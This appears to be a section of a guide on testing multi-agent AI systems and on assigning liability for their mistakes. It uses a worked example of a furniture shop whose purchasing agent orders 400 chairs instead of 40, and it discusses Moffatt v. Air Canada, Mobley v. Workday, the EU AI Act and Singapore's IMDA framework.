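Reid and colleagues advise comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the agents' models or connections, or the judge changes. Checking against a stronger model is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues compared their candidate judges with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which measures agreement between models more than accuracy. A model judge is unnecessary when software can check the result directly, such as whether a payment matched an order.

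### How much testing is worth paying for

Suppose the furniture shop has 20 scenarios, runs each 150 times and pays €0.50 per run. One full round costs €1,500. If each of the six agents changes once a month and the shop repeats the full round after each change, it spends €9,000 a month, not including pay for people to read the results.

It could instead rerun the five scenarios that a change is most likely to affect, 30 times each, for €75. For each scenario, this gives a 96% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, but less than a 50% chance of seeing one that occurs in 2% of runs. That may be acceptable for a €40 refund but not for a large order.

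It is probably better to set up spending caps, linked logs and a working shutdown procedure before building a large set of tests, because these controls can limit losses from failures nobody predicted. Agents that only read public information may need little more than a short trial.

Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the system with a single agent doing the same work, which would need much less of this testing.

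## Who answers for harm when several agents or vendors are involved?

Some failures will get past a company's tests and alerts, and somebody then has to bear the loss. That raises three questions: which agent caused the outcome, whom it acted for, and who must pay or put things right. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and the principals responsible for them. It doesn't determine who pays, because a law or contract can make a company pay even when its agent made no mistake.

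### One order and four organisations

Suppose the furniture shop wants 40 folding chairs. Vendor C supplies the shop's purchasing agent, which runs on Model Y from a separate model company. The chair manufacturer has its own agent for taking orders.

1. The purchasing agent asks for 40 chairs.
2. The manufacturer's agent replies that the chairs come in packs of ten and asks how many packs the shop wants.
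3. The purchasing agent answers "40".
4. The manufacturer's agent sends a confirmation for 400 chairs at €12 each, and the purchasing agent accepts it.

The order costs €4,800, and a person has to approve only orders above €5,000. Nobody notices the mistake until the chairs arrive, and returning 360 of them costs the shop €1,500. The shop then learns that Vendor C moved the agent to a new version of Model Y the day before the order, without giving the 30 days' notice the contract requires.

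The purchasing agent made the mistake, and it was acting for the shop, even though other companies host it and run its model. Working out who pays is harder. The manufacturer sent a clear confirmation and received an acceptance, so the shop probably can't make the manufacturer pay for the return. The shop can try to recover the €1,500 from Vendor C, which can try to recover it from the model company, but each claim depends on a different contract. The law also differs between countries, so the outcomes below are likely, not certain.

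| What the records show | Who probably bears the €1,500 |
| --- | --- |
| The confirmation clearly stated 400 chairs | The shop, unless it can recover the money from Vendor C |
| The confirmation stated 40 chairs, but the manufacturer sent 400 | The manufacturer |
| Vendor C gave no notice, and the shop's usual tests would have caught the error | Vendor C, up to the limit in its contract |
| The model company broke a promise to Vendor C to keep the old version available | Vendor C first, then the model company as far as its terms allow |

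### Three ways tracing can fail

Sometimes the records are missing or withheld. The shop's log contains the messages, but only Vendor C's log shows which version of the model wrote them. If Vendor C has deleted that log or refuses to share it, the shop can't show that the update had anything to do with the mistake. Vendor C may have a strong reason to refuse, because the log may show that it was at fault.

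Even complete records may not be enough to identify the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the harm. An investigator can replay the order and correct one step at a time. If the purchasing agent answers "4", the shop gets the 40 chairs it wanted. If the agent answers "40" but rejects the confirmation, the shop also avoids the loss. Since either correction works, replaying the order doesn't show which error to blame. That makes little difference when one agent made both errors. But if one vendor's agent negotiates orders and another vendor's agent approves them, which vendor pays may depend on which error is blamed.

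Replays can also give different results. Suppose the new version of Model Y makes this mistake in 30% of replays and the old one in 10%. If the update only added mistakes and prevented none, there is a two-thirds chance that the update caused this mistake ((30 − 10) ÷ 30). That could satisfy a court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused it. If the old version failed in 20% of replays, the chance would be only one-third. The shop might then lose its claim, even though the update made the mistake 50% more common.

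In other cases no step is decisive, because every action was reasonable. Suppose the shop needs 100 chairs and has room for 130. The shop's own instructions add 20 as spare stock. Vendor C's software adds 20 by default in case a delivery runs late, and Model Y adds 20 because the sales forecast is uncertain. The manufacturer's agent offers another 20 at half price, and the purchasing agent accepts, which brings the order to 180.

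The order comes to 180 chairs. Storing the 50 that don't fit in the warehouse costs €20 per chair, or €1,000 in total. If any one of the four additions had been left out, the order would still have been 160 chairs, 30 more than the warehouse can hold. Each party can therefore correctly say that the warehouse would have overflowed even without its addition.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can't avoid responsibility simply by blaming its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 to Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

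Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might therefore win a similar case, and a customer harmed by a series of reasonable actions might get no compensation.

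Air Canada was in the best position to prove what the reduced fare would have been but provided no evidence, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts treat missing agent logs the same way, a company will have less to gain by withholding them.

The decision is a weaker guide to disputes between a deployer and its vendors. The small-claims tribunal didn't consider who had built the chatbot, and its rulings don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and a company would presumably find it even harder to disown an agent it had authorised to make payments.

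### Mobley v. Workday

A prominent US case against Workday, which sells hiring software, concerns whether a vendor can be liable as well as its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person had read the application.

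In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the main claims. The laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for the employer. The question is therefore about Workday itself, not whether its software is a legal person. The court held that a vendor may be liable if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

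The judge tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The court distinguished vendors that supply a simple tool, such as a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the dividing line should be how much the vendor's product influences the decision. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation to reject someone, it has the same effect as an automatic rejection. But a company that publishes an open model for employers to run themselves would not be their agent, because the employers haven't delegated anything to the company.

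This would give Vendor D, which supplies the furniture shop's recruitment agent, more reason to worry than the maker of the underlying model. It would not help the shop with its chairs, because the ruling depends on the wording of employment laws.

In June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Workday is now trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November, one opposing a nationwide class action and the other asking the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age-discrimination claims.

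Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that each employer configures the software and decides whom to reject. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Missing records can matter a lot in a dispute like this because an applicant usually can't tell which features an employer had switched on.

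Some states have written similar principles into their rules. According to Chang, California's October 2025 employment regulations define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated system. Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The Connecticut law keeps the employer responsible, and California's regulations can make the vendor responsible too.

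### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers before any harm occurs. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that one company can be both.

The division matters most for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The shop's recruitment agent would probably count as high-risk, but its refund and purchasing agents probably wouldn't. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent, trained people with enough authority to oversee it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

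These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without building anything. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen:

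- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the shop's staff rewrite the instructions of the triage agent, which sorts customer complaints, so that it sorts job applications. The shop would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system. Vendor A, which supplied the agent, would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to give the shop technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

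Vendor A has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The shop would then have to meet the provider's obligations without the vendor's help. A deployer should check for this restriction before using an agent for a new purpose.

It is less clear how large a change counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

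The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and other components, specifying the information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. For the recruitment agent, Vendor D would need such an agreement with the maker of Model X, and the shop could ask whether one exists.

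Other law, such as contract, negligence and discrimination law, determines who compensates a rejected applicant or pays for unwanted chairs. But documents a company produces under the Act could become useful evidence in a claim.

### Singapore's division of responsibility

IMDA's voluntary framework starts from the principle that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions. It also names the other parties involved. The table applies the framework's roles to the mistaken order for 400 chairs.

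| Role | In the chair order | What this party could have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The maker of Model Y | How reliably the model distinguishes packs from chairs |
| Platform provider | The cloud company on whose platform Vendor C built the agent | Whether older model versions stay available |
| System provider or app developer | Vendor C | The agent's instructions, its checks and the notice of the update |
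| Tooling provider | The company that supplies the ordering tool | Whether the tool displays the total number of chairs |
| Deployer | The shop | The approval limit, and a check against past orders |
| End user | The employee who asked for 40 chairs | Whether anyone compares the confirmation with the request |

IMDA advises deployers to divide responsibilities with outside companies in their contracts, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. It doesn't list each company's duties itself. If the contracts leave gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. A small business that has to sign a standard contract will therefore keep most of the responsibility by default.

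The framework is more specific about responsibilities inside an organisation. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and limits, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. At PwC Singapore, the owner of the report-drafting application remains accountable for its responsible use, even though another team builds and maintains it. The furniture shop could likewise make its head of purchasing accountable for the agent's orders, whichever vendor supplies the agent.

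### Who should pay?

The law could hold the deployer, the vendor or several companies liable for a loss, and insurance could cover part of it. The overflowing warehouse is a hard case for each approach because nobody acted unreasonably.

**Making the deployer pay** works fairly well there. Only the shop knew it had room for 130 chairs, and one check against that number would have prevented the whole €1,000 loss. If the shop bears the loss, it has a reason to add the check. It also gives a harmed customer one obvious company to claim from, as Moffatt had.

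It works less well when no deployer can see the agents' combined effect, as when thousands of shoppers' agents switch electricity supplier at once. Making each shopper pay for part of the disruption wouldn't prevent it. Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close, and leave policymakers to decide whether to intervene.

The case for **making the vendor pay** is strongest when the vendor can fix the fault. Suppose a fault costs each of 700 customers €100 a year, or €70,000 in total, and the vendor could repair it for €10,000. No customer will sue over €100, so liability helps only if the customers can claim together or a regulator acts for them. This is one reason the dispute over group claims against Workday matters.

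Chang argues that such liability wouldn't paralyse the software industry, as vendors may claim it would, because staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades. Chang adds that vendors and customers can redistribute the cost through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Indemnities are less reassuring for a small buyer, which has little bargaining power and may have to indemnify the vendor.

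In the warehouse case, Vendor C has no fault to fix. Its default of 20 extra chairs probably suits most of its customers, and making the vendor pay could lead it to remove a useful default.

**Sharing the loss** seems fairer, but the shares are hard to calculate. Removing any one party's 20 chairs would have saved €400, but if all four parties paid that amount, they would pay €1,600 for a €1,000 loss. Charging only for chairs beyond the warehouse's limit doesn't work either, because the result depends on whose chairs count first. Averaging over every possible order gives €250 each. This calculation is easy here because the contributions are equal, but real contributions rarely are, and getting records from four companies could cost more than €1,000.

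Some legal systems let an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to pursue the others. This protects a customer if one company goes bankrupt, but the customer must usually still show that each company did something legally wrong. Companies that deal with each other regularly could avoid arguing over small losses they can't trace by agreeing in advance to split them. For example, the shop and the manufacturer might share such losses equally up to €2,000 and investigate only larger ones.

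**Insurance** that covers the shop's own losses could pay without anyone identifying a decisive step, provided it includes mistakes by AI agents. Liability insurance covers what a company legally owes to others. If nobody is legally at fault for the overflow, it won't pay, so requiring AI developers to buy it wouldn't help the shop.

That last condition may be hard to meet. Agent Liability EU (2026), an unsigned compliance site, reports that specialist insurers are developing cover for AI while general insurers are adding exclusions. This is weak evidence about the market, but a deployer can easily check its own policies for such exclusions.

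Shared models create a further problem for insurers. An insurer that collects €200 a year from each of 1,000 shops can pay ten claims of €20,000, but not the 1,000 such claims that one faulty model update could cause. It therefore needs to know which model each customer's agents run on, and may charge more or limit its cover when too many customers depend on the same one.
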